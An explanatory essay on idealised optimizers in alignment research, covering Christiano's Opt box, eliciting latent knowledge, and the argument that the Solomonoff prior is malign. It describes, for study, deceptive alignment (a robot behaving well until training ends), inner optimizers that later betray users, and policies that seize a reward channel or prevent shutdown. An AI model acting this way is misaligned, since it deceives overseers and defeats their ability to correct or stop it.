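# Toy Models of Optimization and Modern Machine Learning: Searching over Programs versus Gradient-Based Training

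## Background: searching over programs and training by gradient descent

Machine learning is a way of obtaining a computer program without writing it by hand. A programmer who wants a machine to play tic-tac-toe can specify what to do in every position, or she can set up a search through possible programs and keep one that wins. Today's large AI systems come from a form of the second method. Engineers take a neural network, which is in effect a big formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and use a procedure called gradient descent to change the numbers slightly and repeatedly until the network does well.

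The outcome of that procedure is hard to analyse, so researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, sometimes reason about a much simpler, imaginary optimizer that returns the best program for any goal they name. This toy model allows cleaner arguments than a real network does. Whether the conclusions also hold for real networks depends on how similar the two kinds of search are. Several differences appear even in a task small enough to do by hand.

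### Learning as a search

Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes machine learning as “searching over computer programs”. Such a search requires a space of candidates, data to test them on, a way of scoring them, and a procedure for moving through the space. The scoring function is called the *objective*. In Cotra's tic-tac-toe example, a candidate scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In other settings, practitioners measure error instead and call the objective a *loss*, which they try to minimize. A *policy* is any program or network that chooses actions or answers. The candidates in the tic-tac-toe example are policies that take the list of moves so far and return a legal next move.

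The simplest search procedure is brute force, which here means playing every possible strategy against every other and keeping the best. This requires no skill at the game, but the number of strategies soon becomes enormous.

### One small task, solved twice

Suppose the data are the nine bits 011011011 and the task is to predict what comes next.

Consider a simple language in which each program is a block of bits, and running it prints the block over and over. A program search tries the blocks from shortest to longest and compares each one's output with the data, 011011011. All six blocks of one or two bits fail, as do 000, 001 and 010. The tenth candidate, 011, reproduces all nine bits, so the search stops and predicts that the next bit is 0. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) calls this method length-first program enumeration. The paper describes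 it for general programming languages, where some programs never finish running, so its version rejects any candidate that exceeds a time limit.

Searching this way is difficult because the list is so long. About two million other candidates may come before a repeating block of 20 bits, and two trillion before a block of 40 bits. Singhal and colleagues point out that an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10²⁰ programs of length 20.

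A tiny network is enough for this example. It multiplies each of the last two bits, *a* and *b*, by an adjustable number called a *weight*, adds a third adjustable number *c*, and converts the total into a probability that the next bit is 1. This probability is *p* = σ(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps 0 to one half. The data contain three situations: 01 is followed by 1, 11 by 0, and 10 by 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct bit, summed over the three situations.

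All three numbers start at zero, so the network gives every bit a probability of one half. The *gradient* is a list with one entry for each adjustable number, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly while the others stayed fixed. At the start, the entries for the two weights are zero, because the situations that would raise a weight and those that would lower it cancel out. The entry for *c* is not zero, because two of the three answers are 1. A first step of size 1 against the gradient therefore raises *c* to 0.5 and leaves the weights unchanged. The network now considers 1 the more probable bit in every situation, which is wrong after 11, and the second step corrects for this by lowering both weights to about −0.24. After five steps the weights are near −0.69 and *c* is near 1.33, and the more probable bit is the right one in all three situations. The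 margin after 11 is still small, with 1 given a probability of 0.49, but further steps widen it.

Gradient descent is a *local search* method, meaning that it keeps one candidate and improves it through small changes. In Cotra's account, the simplest local search makes some random tweaks, tests them all and keeps the best. Testing enough tweaks is infeasible with billions of weights, but the gradient gives a useful direction for every weight at once. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of data at each step, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They also stack many units like the one above in layers. By a well-known theorem, a large enough network can represent virtually any function given the right weights, but the search won't necessarily find those weights.

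Two zeros in a row never occur in the example's data. The rules "predict 1 unless the last two bits were both 1" and "predict 1 if the last two bits differ" both fit the data, but after 00 the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The trained network gives 1 a probability of 0.79 after 00. No setting of its three numbers computes the second rule, so it could hardly have favoured 0. A learning procedure's *inductive bias* is its preference among candidates that fit the data equally well. This network's bias comes from its architecture, while length-first enumeration favours short programs because they come first in the list.

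### Three idealised searches

Paul Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, imagined a magic box called Opt. The user gives it a program U that assigns a number to every string of *n* bits, and the box returns a string with the highest number. Christiano stipulates that this takes only as much compute as running U *n* times. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ runs, so for *n* = 100, brute force needs about 10³⁰ runs, while the box uses the compute of 100. No real algorithm could do this in the worst case, as Christiano agreed in reply to a commenter. He proposed the box to ask whether anyone could build a safe AI with it.

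Opt selects only for score. Suppose the strings are twelve-bit blocks in the little language above, and U counts how many of the nine observed bits a block reproduces. The eight blocks that begin with 011011011 all get the maximum score, regardless of their last three bits. Only one of them continues the pattern, and the definition of Opt doesn't specify which of the eight Opt returns. A user who prefers short or regular programs has to write that preference into U.

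Solomonoff induction has a built-in preference for simplicity, measured by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a program down. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrasts a string that can be described briefly as "32 repetitions of '01'" with one that has no description simpler than itself. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and switching to a different universal programming language changes it by at most a fixed constant.

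Ray Solomonoff's proposal, from the 1960s, was to predict with every program at once. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the prior probability of a string *x* is

P(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. The probability that the symbol *a* comes next is then P(*xa*) / P(*x*). A program of 10 bits therefore counts for 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits, and a program whose output contradicts the data counts for nothing. Strictly speaking, the method never chooses a program, but the shortest surviving ones dominate the sum. Hutter notes that its predictions converge rapidly to the truth on any sequence that a computer could generate. Unfortunately no computer can carry it out, because nobody can run through infinitely many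 programs, some of which never halt. A variant due to Leonid Levin adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. That makes the quantity computable, and the corresponding search still carries an enormous constant factor in its running time.

A *minimal circuit* is the network with the fewest logic gates that does a given job. For the bit sequence above, suppose the inputs are the last two bits and the only available gate is NAND, which outputs 0 exactly when both of its inputs are 1. One gate then predicts the sequence perfectly. The rival rule, which checks whether the two bits differ, takes four gates, so a search for the smallest circuit rejects it. Having few gates and having a short description are different kinds of simplicity. A few lines of code can loop a billion times, whereas a circuit has no loops and needs a separate gate for each elementary operation. Counting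 gates therefore penalises long computations, whereas the Solomonoff weighting does not. Christiano drew this contrast in an informal 2018 post, *Open question*, where he traced the danger he saw in Solomonoff induction to “too much compute”.

### When the chosen program is itself an optimizer

He was worried about what a search may return. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not, because the people who designed it to hold water in did the searching. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, that network is an *inner optimizer*. Hubinger and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer"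 for it, and older posts such as Christiano's use "daemon".

Description length is one reason a search over programs might return a general problem-solving procedure. Suppose the task is to get through a single long maze. A program that lists every turn is long, while a general procedure for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. A search that favours short programs may therefore return the general procedure, even though the task involves only one maze.

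The goal of an inner optimizer need not match the objective used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In training, reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently walk to a red object instead of a door. This is the same ambiguity as with the two zeros, except that here the training data don't determine a goal.

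*Deceptive alignment* is a more worrying case, in which a system has a different goal and behaves well during training in order to be selected. The same paper illustrates it with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The designers want the robot to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. If it fails to go to A in either of the first two runs, the training process changes its goal to A. After those two runs, its goal no longer changes. The robot reaches B only once if it goes there on the first run, but three times if it goes to A twice first. A robot that knows all this will therefore reach B most often by behaving as the designers want until training ends.

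The story holds only if the inner optimizer has a goal that extends beyond the current run, some understanding of the selection process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately made a theoretical case for it in 2019, and they described the conditions under which training produces any inner optimizer as very poorly understood.

### The searches side by side

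| | Opt | Solomonoff induction | Minimal circuit | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Space searched** | All strings of *n* bits, which may encode programs | All programs for a universal computer | All circuits that do the job | All settings of the weights in one fixed network |
| **Information used at each step** | None specified; the answer comes in one go | Each program's length and its agreement with the data | Each circuit's gate count and whether it works | The gradient at the current weights, from a batch of data |
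| **Guarantee** | The highest score there is | Convergence to the truth on any computable sequence | No smaller circuit does the job | Local improvement from small steps; in general no promise of the best network |
| **Cost** | *n* runs of U by stipulation, 2ⁿ by brute force | Infinite | Finite, with no efficient method known | Often nearly proportional to the amount of data |
| **Dependence on the path taken** | None | None | None | Possible: the starting weights and every later step can affect the result |

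The last row follows from the second. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current parameters, so it may never reach a network that scores very well if all the networks around it score badly. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue *reachability*. Local search can reach a program only along a path where performance improves more or less steadily. This may be a serious obstacle for inner optimizers, since a large part of a search algorithm might have to be present before any of it improves performance. Opt and the other two ideal searches don't have this problem.

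Christiano claimed only that Opt is “vaguely similar to modern ML”, mainly when the strings encode programs. In the discussion under his post, he added that a single step of local search feels much like generating some options and picking the best, but that training's long sequence of such steps might help. Some arguments apply across the table's columns. The red-door example needs only a search that selects on performance and data that fit two goals equally well, which all four columns have in common. An argument that begins “the highest-scoring program would...” depends on the guarantee row, where gradient training guarantees little, and an argument from the shortest program depends on a bias that neural networks may or may not share. To tell whether a conclusion about alignment drawn from an ideal search applies to gradient training, we need to check which rows of the table it depends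 on and whether gradient training differs there in a way that would change the conclusion.

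## The idealised optimizer and the alignment problem it poses

Christiano wanted to know whether people could use his imaginary box to build an aligned AI, or whether wide access to it would end in disaster. Christiano defines the box in one line:

Opt(U) = argmaxₓ U(*x*), for *x* in {0,1}ⁿ.

Here {0,1}ⁿ is the set of all strings of *n* bits, and "argmax" means the string with the highest score under U. Opt takes only as long as *n* runs of U. If *n* is 40 and each run takes one millisecond, Opt needs 40 milliseconds, whereas trying all 2⁴⁰ strings (about 1.1 trillion) would take about 35 years. Each further bit adds one millisecond to Opt's time and doubles the brute-force time.

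If U makes random choices, its score for a string varies from run to run. Christiano suggests that Opt then returns a random string whose expected score is within one standard deviation of the best, and he doubts that the details matter much.

### Finding the best string from yes/no answers

A humbler device would be enough to build something like Opt. It answers only one kind of question: is there a string that begins with this prefix and scores at least *t*? Take *n* = 3 and these scores:

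| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The user first looks for the best score, with no prefix fixed. She asks whether any string scores at least 4, then at least 6, then at least 7. The answer is yes each time, and since the scores are known to lie between 0 and 7, the best is 7. She then fixes the bits one at a time by asking whether any string with a given prefix scores at least 7. For the prefix 0 the answer is no, because the best of those strings scores 5, so the first bit is 1. For 10 the answer is yes, so the second bit is 0. For 100 the answer is no, because it scores 3, so the string must be 101.

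That took six questions, a small saving over the eight runs of U that brute force takes. But the number of questions grows only in proportion to the length of the string and the number of digits in the scores. With 40-bit strings and 20-bit scores, the user needs 60 questions instead of 1.1 trillion runs.

Local search can fail even on this table. Suppose a search starts at 010, compares the three strings that differ from it by one bit, and moves to the best one, 110, which scores 6. All three neighbours of 110 score lower, so the search stops there and never reaches 101. Opt doesn't have this problem, and Christiano counts this as one of the ways it is easier to reason about than real training.

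Computer scientists call the yes/no question above an NP problem because a "yes" has a short proof, the string itself, which can be checked with one run of U. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows whether P equals NP, though most experts believe it does not. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program could answer every one of the user's questions, and the procedure above would turn that program into a working version of Opt. This Opt might still be too slow to use, because a running time that grows with the hundredth power of *n* is also polynomial. Conversely, a real Opt would imply that P = NP. If U returns 1 when a string satisfies a given logical formula and 0 when it does not, a single call to Opt solves the satisfiability problem, to which every NP problem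 reduces.

Whether anyone can prove that no real algorithm matches Opt depends on what the algorithm may do with U. If it may only run U, the proof is easy, because the one string it has not yet tried may be the best. If it may also read U's code, proving that no polynomial-time method exists is equivalent to proving that P and NP differ, which no one has done. Wei Dai concluded in a comment, and Christiano agreed, that a safe design can keep up with a dangerous one only by calling Opt as well, since nothing else is known to match Opt's stipulated speed.

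### A dangerous AI in two calls

Christiano calls his dangerous design an *unaligned benchmark*, meaning a simple and capable but unsafe system that a safe system has to match.

The builders first collect data from many sensors, including a reward channel, a number that records how well things are going. They then call Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well. Christiano leaves out the details, but U could, for instance, be the logarithm of the probability that a candidate program gave to the recorded data. Next, they call Opt to find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M. Here U runs a simulation in which the candidate policy chooses an action and M predicts the sensor readings and reward that follow. These steps repeat as far ahead as the builders choose, and U returns the total reward. The builders then let the winning policy act in the world.

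Christiano worries that if the time horizon is long and the reward channel is hard to influence, the system may skilfully acquire influence because this helps it earn reward, even though nobody asked it to seek power. If the reward is a factory's daily output, the best policy over a single day is probably just to run the machines well. Over thirty years, a policy that also buys up suppliers and prevents anyone from switching the system off may produce more, and if M predicts this, Opt will choose that policy. Rohin Shah, who drafted a summary of the post in the comments, named a more direct danger, that the system will try to seize the reward channel. Making the channel hard to influence helps prevent this, but doesn't change the system's incentives in the factory example.

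The argument depends on M. Opt guarantees that M scores as well as any program on the data already recorded, but those data may contain little information about actions nobody has tried. A policy that performs very well inside M could exploit M's mistakes and then fail in reality. Christiano concedes that this "isn't a great design" and offers it only as a benchmark.

### What a safe rival has to match

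In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano defines an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. He also argues that safety alone is not enough. If handing work to AI systems is far more efficient than any alternative, people who dislike the effects can't easily opt out, and agreeing to abstain together may be very hard. If a safe system were a thousand times slower than the benchmark, people would still be tempted to use the benchmark.

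Christiano therefore sets two conditions. The safe AI must acquire influence as effectively as the benchmark, but use it to give people security and the resources to reflect and grow wiser, while remaining responsive to their instructions. It must also use nearly the same amount of compute. Ideally, the extra compute, as a share of the total, shrinks to zero as the models grow, and at worst it stays a constant factor. The benchmark makes two calls to Opt, so a safe design that makes twenty calls of the same size uses ten times as much compute. A design that needs more and more calls as the models grow fails the second condition.

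The efficiency condition rules out many solutions, and Dai proposed dropping it at first. He reasoned that if nobody can design an aligned AI even with unlimited calls, then presumably nobody can design a competitive one either. Christiano asked what would then count as a solution, and whether a program that imitates a human and runs very fast would qualify. Dai guessed not, because the imitation might have selfish goals. Christiano was willing to allow a polynomial slowdown but advised against dropping the condition entirely, because he did not expect the unrestricted problem to pose very similar difficulties.

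### What the policy "knows"

Christiano proposes using Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, which answers questions in a way that reflects "everything π knows". The builders could then ask π⁺ what to do. Its answers would draw on all of π's skill at acquiring influence, so nobody would lose anything by using it in place of π. It would also know enough about human preferences to be corrigible, which roughly means it would help people correct it. The proposal still requires finding an objective that rewards good answers and showing that there is a suitable π⁺ only slightly more complicated than π.

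Christiano admits that what π knows is hard to define. As a first attempt, he defines it as what an idealised Bayesian would believe after learning that π achieves a high reward. A Bayesian is a reasoner who assigns a probability to every possibility and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

Suppose that π runs a greenhouse and closes the vents whenever the humidity drops in a certain pattern. An observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this pattern means frost is coming. She expects a policy with the highest possible reward to close the vents 95 per cent of the time if frost is coming and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. When she sees the vents close, her estimate of the chance of frost rises to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68 per cent. In this sense π "knows" about the frost. If π came from a sloppier search, and she expected the vents to close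 60 per cent of the time before a frost and 40 per cent otherwise, the same observation would raise her estimate only to 14 per cent. This is presumably why Christiano expects the inference to be more straightforward for an optimal policy.

The example is easy because the observer already has the concept of frost and knows how it relates to the reward. In general, the ideal Bayesian has to weigh every hypothesis about the world, which no computer can do, and π's code may contain nothing that corresponds to "frost". The builders must also write a U that scores true answers highly, even for questions whose answers they do not know.

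*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) takes up this last difficulty in a setting very close to the benchmark, where an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A trained predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search picks the actions with the best-looking video. Some actions protect the diamond. Others let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

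The obvious plan, training the reporter on easy cases where people are sure of the answer, may not make it answer hard questions honestly, because two quite different reporters would do well in such training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports that it is in a robber's pack. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that instead. The two agree when people can see everything that matters, but the human simulator gives the wrong answer when there is a false picture in front of the camera.

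Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether gradient descent would find the translator or the human simulator. Replacing gradient descent with Opt would not help. If the human labels are perfect, both reporters get the same score, and Opt may return either. If the labels contain even one mistake of the kind people make, the human simulator scores higher, and Opt will never return the translator. The problem is in the objective and the data, so it affects both kinds of search. A learning procedure's inductive bias might favour the translator, and Christiano and colleagues try to arrange this with extra terms in the objective and richer training data. For each version, they describe a case in which it fails.

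They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano then worked, ran a prize competition for ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. The center then worked on a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, which it considered central to its approach. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still cited eliciting a model's latent knowledge as an example of an alignment task that is hard to supervise.

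### What the box can check and what it cannot find

Christiano points out that a user can use Opt to search directly for an input on which a finished policy behaves in a certain way. Suppose she has a program T(π, *x*) that outputs 1 if the policy π behaves badly on the input *x* and 0 otherwise. She holds π fixed and gives T to Opt as a function of *x* alone. If any bad input exists, Opt returns one. No real optimizer is guaranteed to do this. For 20-bit inputs, the search takes 20 runs of T, compared with about a million by brute force.

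She would rather have a policy with no bad inputs, but a commenter named Buck explained why she can't simply ask Opt for one. Her U would have to take a policy and return its score on its worst input. Opt could find that input, but U has to be an ordinary program that can't call Opt, so it must try every input. If policies are also 20 bits long, the call to Opt takes 20 × 2²⁰, or about 21 million, runs of T. If U could call Opt, it would take 20 × 20, or 400.

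The claim "there is an input on which this policy fails" only requires one such input to exist, so checking it is a problem in NP when the test is quick. The claim "there is a policy that passes on every input" adds a "for every" after the "there is", which places it in Σ₂ᴾ (sigma-two), one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that immediately answers any question in some class, and in Buck's words, the box is "an NP oracle, not a Σ2P oracle". This limit exists only because the box is sealed, so one search can't be put inside another. If P were equal to NP, a programmer could write the search as ordinary code and nest searches, and the whole hierarchy would collapse into P.

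Buck saw that checking is still valuable, because the builders can obtain a policy in any way they like, search for an input on which it behaves badly, and refuse to run it if they find one. At worst, they have a system that does nothing, which is better than a dangerous one. They might also add the bad input to a list, call Opt for a policy that behaves well on everything in the list, and check again. Each round rules out at least one policy, but there are 2ⁿ policies, so the definition of Opt does not guarantee that the process ends after a practical number of calls.

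Dai applied the same hierarchy of complexity classes to the work of alignment researchers. He borrowed the idea from the original proposal for AI safety via debate, which describes human versions of these classes, with a person's judgement in place of the quick test. He uses examples from cryptography to show what the levels are like in practice.

| Question | Logical form | Class | How cryptographers deal with it |
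|---|---|---|---|
| Does this design have a flaw? | There is a flaw | NP | Individual researchers find flaws in ciphers |
| Is this design free of flaws? | Every possible attack fails | co-NP | Many people try to break the cipher and fail |
| Is there a design free of flaws? | There is a design against which every attack fails | Σ₂ᴾ | Governments sponsor contests for the whole field |
| Is a flawless design impossible? | For every design there is an attack that works | Π₂ᴾ | They leave it unsolved |

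Dai concluded that even if an aligned AI is impossible, there might be no short, convincing argument that it is. Christiano replied that there is often such an argument when a design problem is impossible, though he granted that this isn't certain. He also doubted that NP problems are easier in any useful sense than Σ₂ᴾ problems, because both classes contain problems that nobody can solve without some special structure to exploit. His doubt seems fair, since the classes describe the worst case and a particular question about AI designs may be far from it. But it doesn't answer Dai's further point that people can easily show others a flaw once they have found it, but can't easily show that there are none.

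### An optimizer inside the answer

A commenter named Ofer raised what may be the most serious objection, which is that any scheme in which Opt returns a program must deal with the possibility that the program is an inner optimizer. Ofer thought this would be very hard unless someone could show that the smallest or fastest program for a job contains no inner optimizer. It is a separate and large question how likely an ideal search is to return a deceptive program.

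Christiano answered with the checking method. If the builders can test whether a program behaves badly on a given input, they can use Opt to search for an input where it does. Ofer objected that a deceptively aligned program adapts to tests by behaving well on exactly those inputs where the builders can catch it. Christiano replied that if the program behaves badly on any input, the search will find that input, and if it behaves well on all of them, there is no problem.

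Christiano's answer is stronger than it may look, because Opt can find inputs that ordinary testing would miss. Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of a particular 2,000-bit number. Ordinary testers and training processes would never find such an input by chance. Opt would find it as easily as any other input of the same length, since it needs only a program that recognises the bad behaviour. The deceptive program is also just a string of bits, so it responds to a given input in the same way whether a tester or the world supplies it (any random choices can count as part of the input).

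Ofer then asked whether "test" meant a single program that gives a verdict on every possible input, which he doubted anyone could write, or the judgement of human researchers, which he did not see how Opt could use. Christiano said he hoped for such a program and expected to get it mostly from Opt, either through a further call or by changing the original call so that the policy came with useful auxiliary functions. The disagreement thus comes down to the test T. Some bad actions are easy to recognise, but a plan that quietly swaps the diamond for a fake is not, and a test that catches it needs much of what π⁺ or an honest reporter was supposed to supply. Christiano more or less grants this when he says that anyone who can't test behaviour on a single input will also have trouble with the original objective. He expected that solving that problem would also solve Ofer's, though he allowed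 that an unaligned learned optimizer might slow learning.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, proposed skipping the reward-seeking policy and using Opt to find a language model that imitates a human researcher's thinking. The model would be run fast and put to work on alignment. Opt would then be used to find a proof that the model will not turn on its users. The proposal defines turning on users as making a prediction that conflicts with those of a large enough share of rival programs, weighted as in Solomonoff induction. Opt is good at searching for proofs of limited length because a checker can verify a proof quickly. The weak point is the assumption, which Gurkenglas acknowledged was a hope, that programs with their own goals make up too small or too divided a share to outweigh the rest.

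### Amplification, debate and the use of a current model

Christiano already had a candidate method for training π⁺ in real machine learning, called *iterated amplification*. A person with many copies of the current model can split a hard question into parts, give the parts to the copies, and combine their answers into a better one than a single copy would produce. Training then teaches the model to give the better answer directly, and the cycle repeats. In *debate*, a related proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Researchers still use both ideas. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, on a variant of debate, in June 2025.

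These methods suit local search because a local search always has a current model. Christiano explained to Dai that this model can help to compute the rewards that determine the next small change. The builders can therefore keep one model and use it to compute the reward before each gradient step. Opt instead takes a fixed U and returns a finished policy, so a scheme that uses each policy to help evaluate the next must call Opt once per round, while the benchmark calls it only twice. Christiano mentioned that one possible way to limit the extra computation is to have copies of a policy half as long oversee each new policy. The lengths *n*, *n*/2, *n*/4 and so on would then add up to less than 2*n*, and the total computation would only double. But he thought a solution for Opt would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

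The polynomial hierarchy also illustrates the mismatch. An opening statement in a debate is good if, for every reply by the opponent, there is an answer that convinces the judge. Each further turn adds another "for every" or "there is" and moves the question up a level in the hierarchy. Dai suggested that this was why Opt could not efficiently run amplification or debate, and Christiano agreed.

Dai pointed out that reusing the current model as the judge also carries a risk. A step that improves the model at its main task might make it worse at judging, which would make every later reward less reliable. Christiano's remedy is to train on both, perhaps with half the weight on the main task and half on the subtasks that come up in evaluation. He listed two remaining difficulties. The mix of subtasks keeps shifting as the model changes, and the builders must ensure that learning both is not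 much harder than learning the main task alone, or the method will not be competitive.

Christiano thought a proof that Opt cannot be aligned would be "slightly bad news" for aligning neural networks. He considered it reasonably likely that local search is easier to align, and said the next step was to construct a simple model of it. But because a single step of local search closely resembles picking the best of several options, he would be surprised if people could align one without the other.

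When *n* is 10, Opt picks the best of 1,024 options. Ten such steps choose among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, as many as one call with *n* = 100. Nobody can intervene during that one call, but between the ten steps the builders can look at the current model, use it to judge the next candidates, and change the objective nine times. A flawed objective may also do less harm when it selects among a thousand options than among 10³⁰, because the thousand are less likely to include one that exploits the flaw badly. But if the builders don't know how to write a safe objective even for one small step, dividing the search into ten steps will not solve the problem.

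### The slow version

Christiano ends with a version of the puzzle that replaces the magical Opt with brute force, so that each call takes 2ⁿ runs of U. The benchmark is then an AI that someone could build and run. It would be terribly inefficient because it tries every program in turn, but a safe rival could use far more computation to match it. Dai asked why this should make the task easier if both versions are black boxes. Christiano accepted Dai's suggested answer, that the builders can try more approaches because they no longer have to treat the search as a black box.

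Extra searches also add proportionally less time under brute force than with Opt. With *n* = 40 and a millisecond per run, the brute-force search takes 35 years, and an extra search over 30-bit strings adds only 12 days. With Opt, the same extra search would add 75 per cent to the time. Suppose that a safe design needs a chain of searches over strings of 1 bit, 2 bits and so on up to 40, with each result helping to judge the next. If every run still takes a millisecond, the chain takes about twice as long as its last search alone under brute force, but more than twenty times as long with Opt. Schemes that resemble amplification, which are impractical with Opt, may therefore be practical with brute-force search, provided that a slightly smaller policy can oversee a slightly larger one.

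Christiano still did not think the slow version was trivial, and he thought it was worth working on. He also thought failure here would be a worse sign than failure with Opt. If people could not compete even with this benchmark, he would feel "relatively pessimistic about aligning ML".

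## Arguments about which program an ideal search returns

Ofer's objection to Opt would fail if someone could show that the program a search returns is never an inner optimizer. Opt's definition doesn't specify how to break ties, so alignment researchers have argued about searches that break them by taking the shortest program or the smallest circuit. Whether such a search returns an inner optimizer seems to depend a good deal on which of these rules it uses.

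### The shortest program

In *Open question*, Christiano wrote that he was "pretty convinced" that inner optimizers are a real problem for Solomonoff induction. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument at length. In outline, it has four premises:

1. Solomonoff induction weighs programs by their length and charges nothing for running time.
2. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and in some of these universes intelligent beings evolve who have goals of their own.
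3. Some of these beings will realise that people elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make decisions, and that they can influence those decisions by making their own universe output accurate predictions.
4. A program that simulates such a universe may be shorter than any program that predicts the same data in a straightforward way.

If all four are true, much of the weight may belong to beings who predict accurately until they reach a decision they want to influence.

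The fourth premise is the strangest, because a detour through another universe does not sound short. Xu explains it with an invented programming language in which every letter of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The language's four-letter command, exec, runs quoted text as ordinary code. A 100-letter program takes 1,000 letters to write directly, but only 140 to write in quotation marks after exec. The shortest way to do nearly anything in this language is to switch to a different one, where any safety features of the first language no longer apply.

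Simulating another universe might offer a similar shortcut. A program that predicts what a certain person will type next by simulating our universe has to contain the laws of physics and directions for finding her keyboard. Suppose the laws take 500 bits and the directions 300, for a total of 800. Now suppose the laws of another universe take 550 bits, and its inhabitants simulate ours and display her typing at a spot that takes only 50 bits to describe. They could have displayed countless other things there, so specifying her typing takes more bits, say 150, which brings the total to 750. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the program that simulates the other universe gets 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion, times as much weight as the one that simulates ours directly.

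Nobody knows the real numbers, but Xu makes rough guesses. He thinks 16 bytes might be enough to specify the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have), an 8-by-8 starting pattern and the choice of a cell to read. He guesses that a universe with intelligent beings might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes, while the data a user has collected by the time she makes an important decision might contain a million bytes. Xu also thinks the beings could single out her data using few bits. They care only about users whose version of Solomonoff induction favours their universe, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only about important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Ignoring all other users and decisions gains them a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits. The shakiest guess is probably that such a small starting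 pattern can give rise to intelligent life, and Xu admits that he is no expert on this.

Xu argues that a program can predict well and later turn on its user without containing an explicit switch. The program contains the laws of a universe, and the beings who live there decide for themselves when to stop cooperating. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts well, because it must also encode the switch. The reply seems right, and it applies to any inner optimizer that can work out for itself when deception would serve its goals.

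Other objections are that the beings might exist but be unable to do much. One is that the simplest way to read data from the Game of Life is to start at the first moment, long before anyone has evolved to control the cells. But a straightforward program also has to start reading its universe at some awkward late time, so this puts both kinds of program at about the same disadvantage. The beings may also be unable to change a cell quickly enough, and would then have to compute their predictions first and broadcast them later, or use a slower cell. Simulating other universes would use computing power that they could devote to things they value. Xu answers that they could share this computation across many universes, though he concedes that they would need more of it if the decisions depend on fine details of history. Finally, beings with different goals might cancel each other out. Xu thinks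 that the simplest universe may dominate the rest, and that the beings in a hundred equally simple universes could agree that each group would act only one per cent of the time.

These replies show at most that the danger is possible. Xu regards his argument as closer to an existence claim, since one suitable universe is enough. Hutter's convergence result limits the damage, because a program that makes a false prediction loses its weight, but the beings might need only one false prediction at the right moment.

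The argument relies heavily on unlimited computation and on a search that considers every program. Gradient training has neither, and no network could simulate a universe for billions of years before giving its first answer. Xu accepts that the argument might not matter in the real world because Solomonoff induction is so hard to compute, though he reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses another well-known problem, that the weights Solomonoff induction gives to programs depend on the choice of universal machine. Xu's beings exploit this dependence when they pick their targets.

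A reviewer of Xu's essay thought the argument needs much less, only that an AI prefers simple explanations, can reason about what other universes probably contain, and looks for hypotheses that explain its own observations directly, so that a hypothesis needs bits to locate the keyboard. Such an AI might conclude that it lives in a simulation and try to please whoever runs it. Another commenter doubted that such abstract reasoning would ever outweigh concrete motives, since it would hardly persuade a person to stab her family. The reviewer replied that people have done very counterintuitive things because they believed in heaven and hell.

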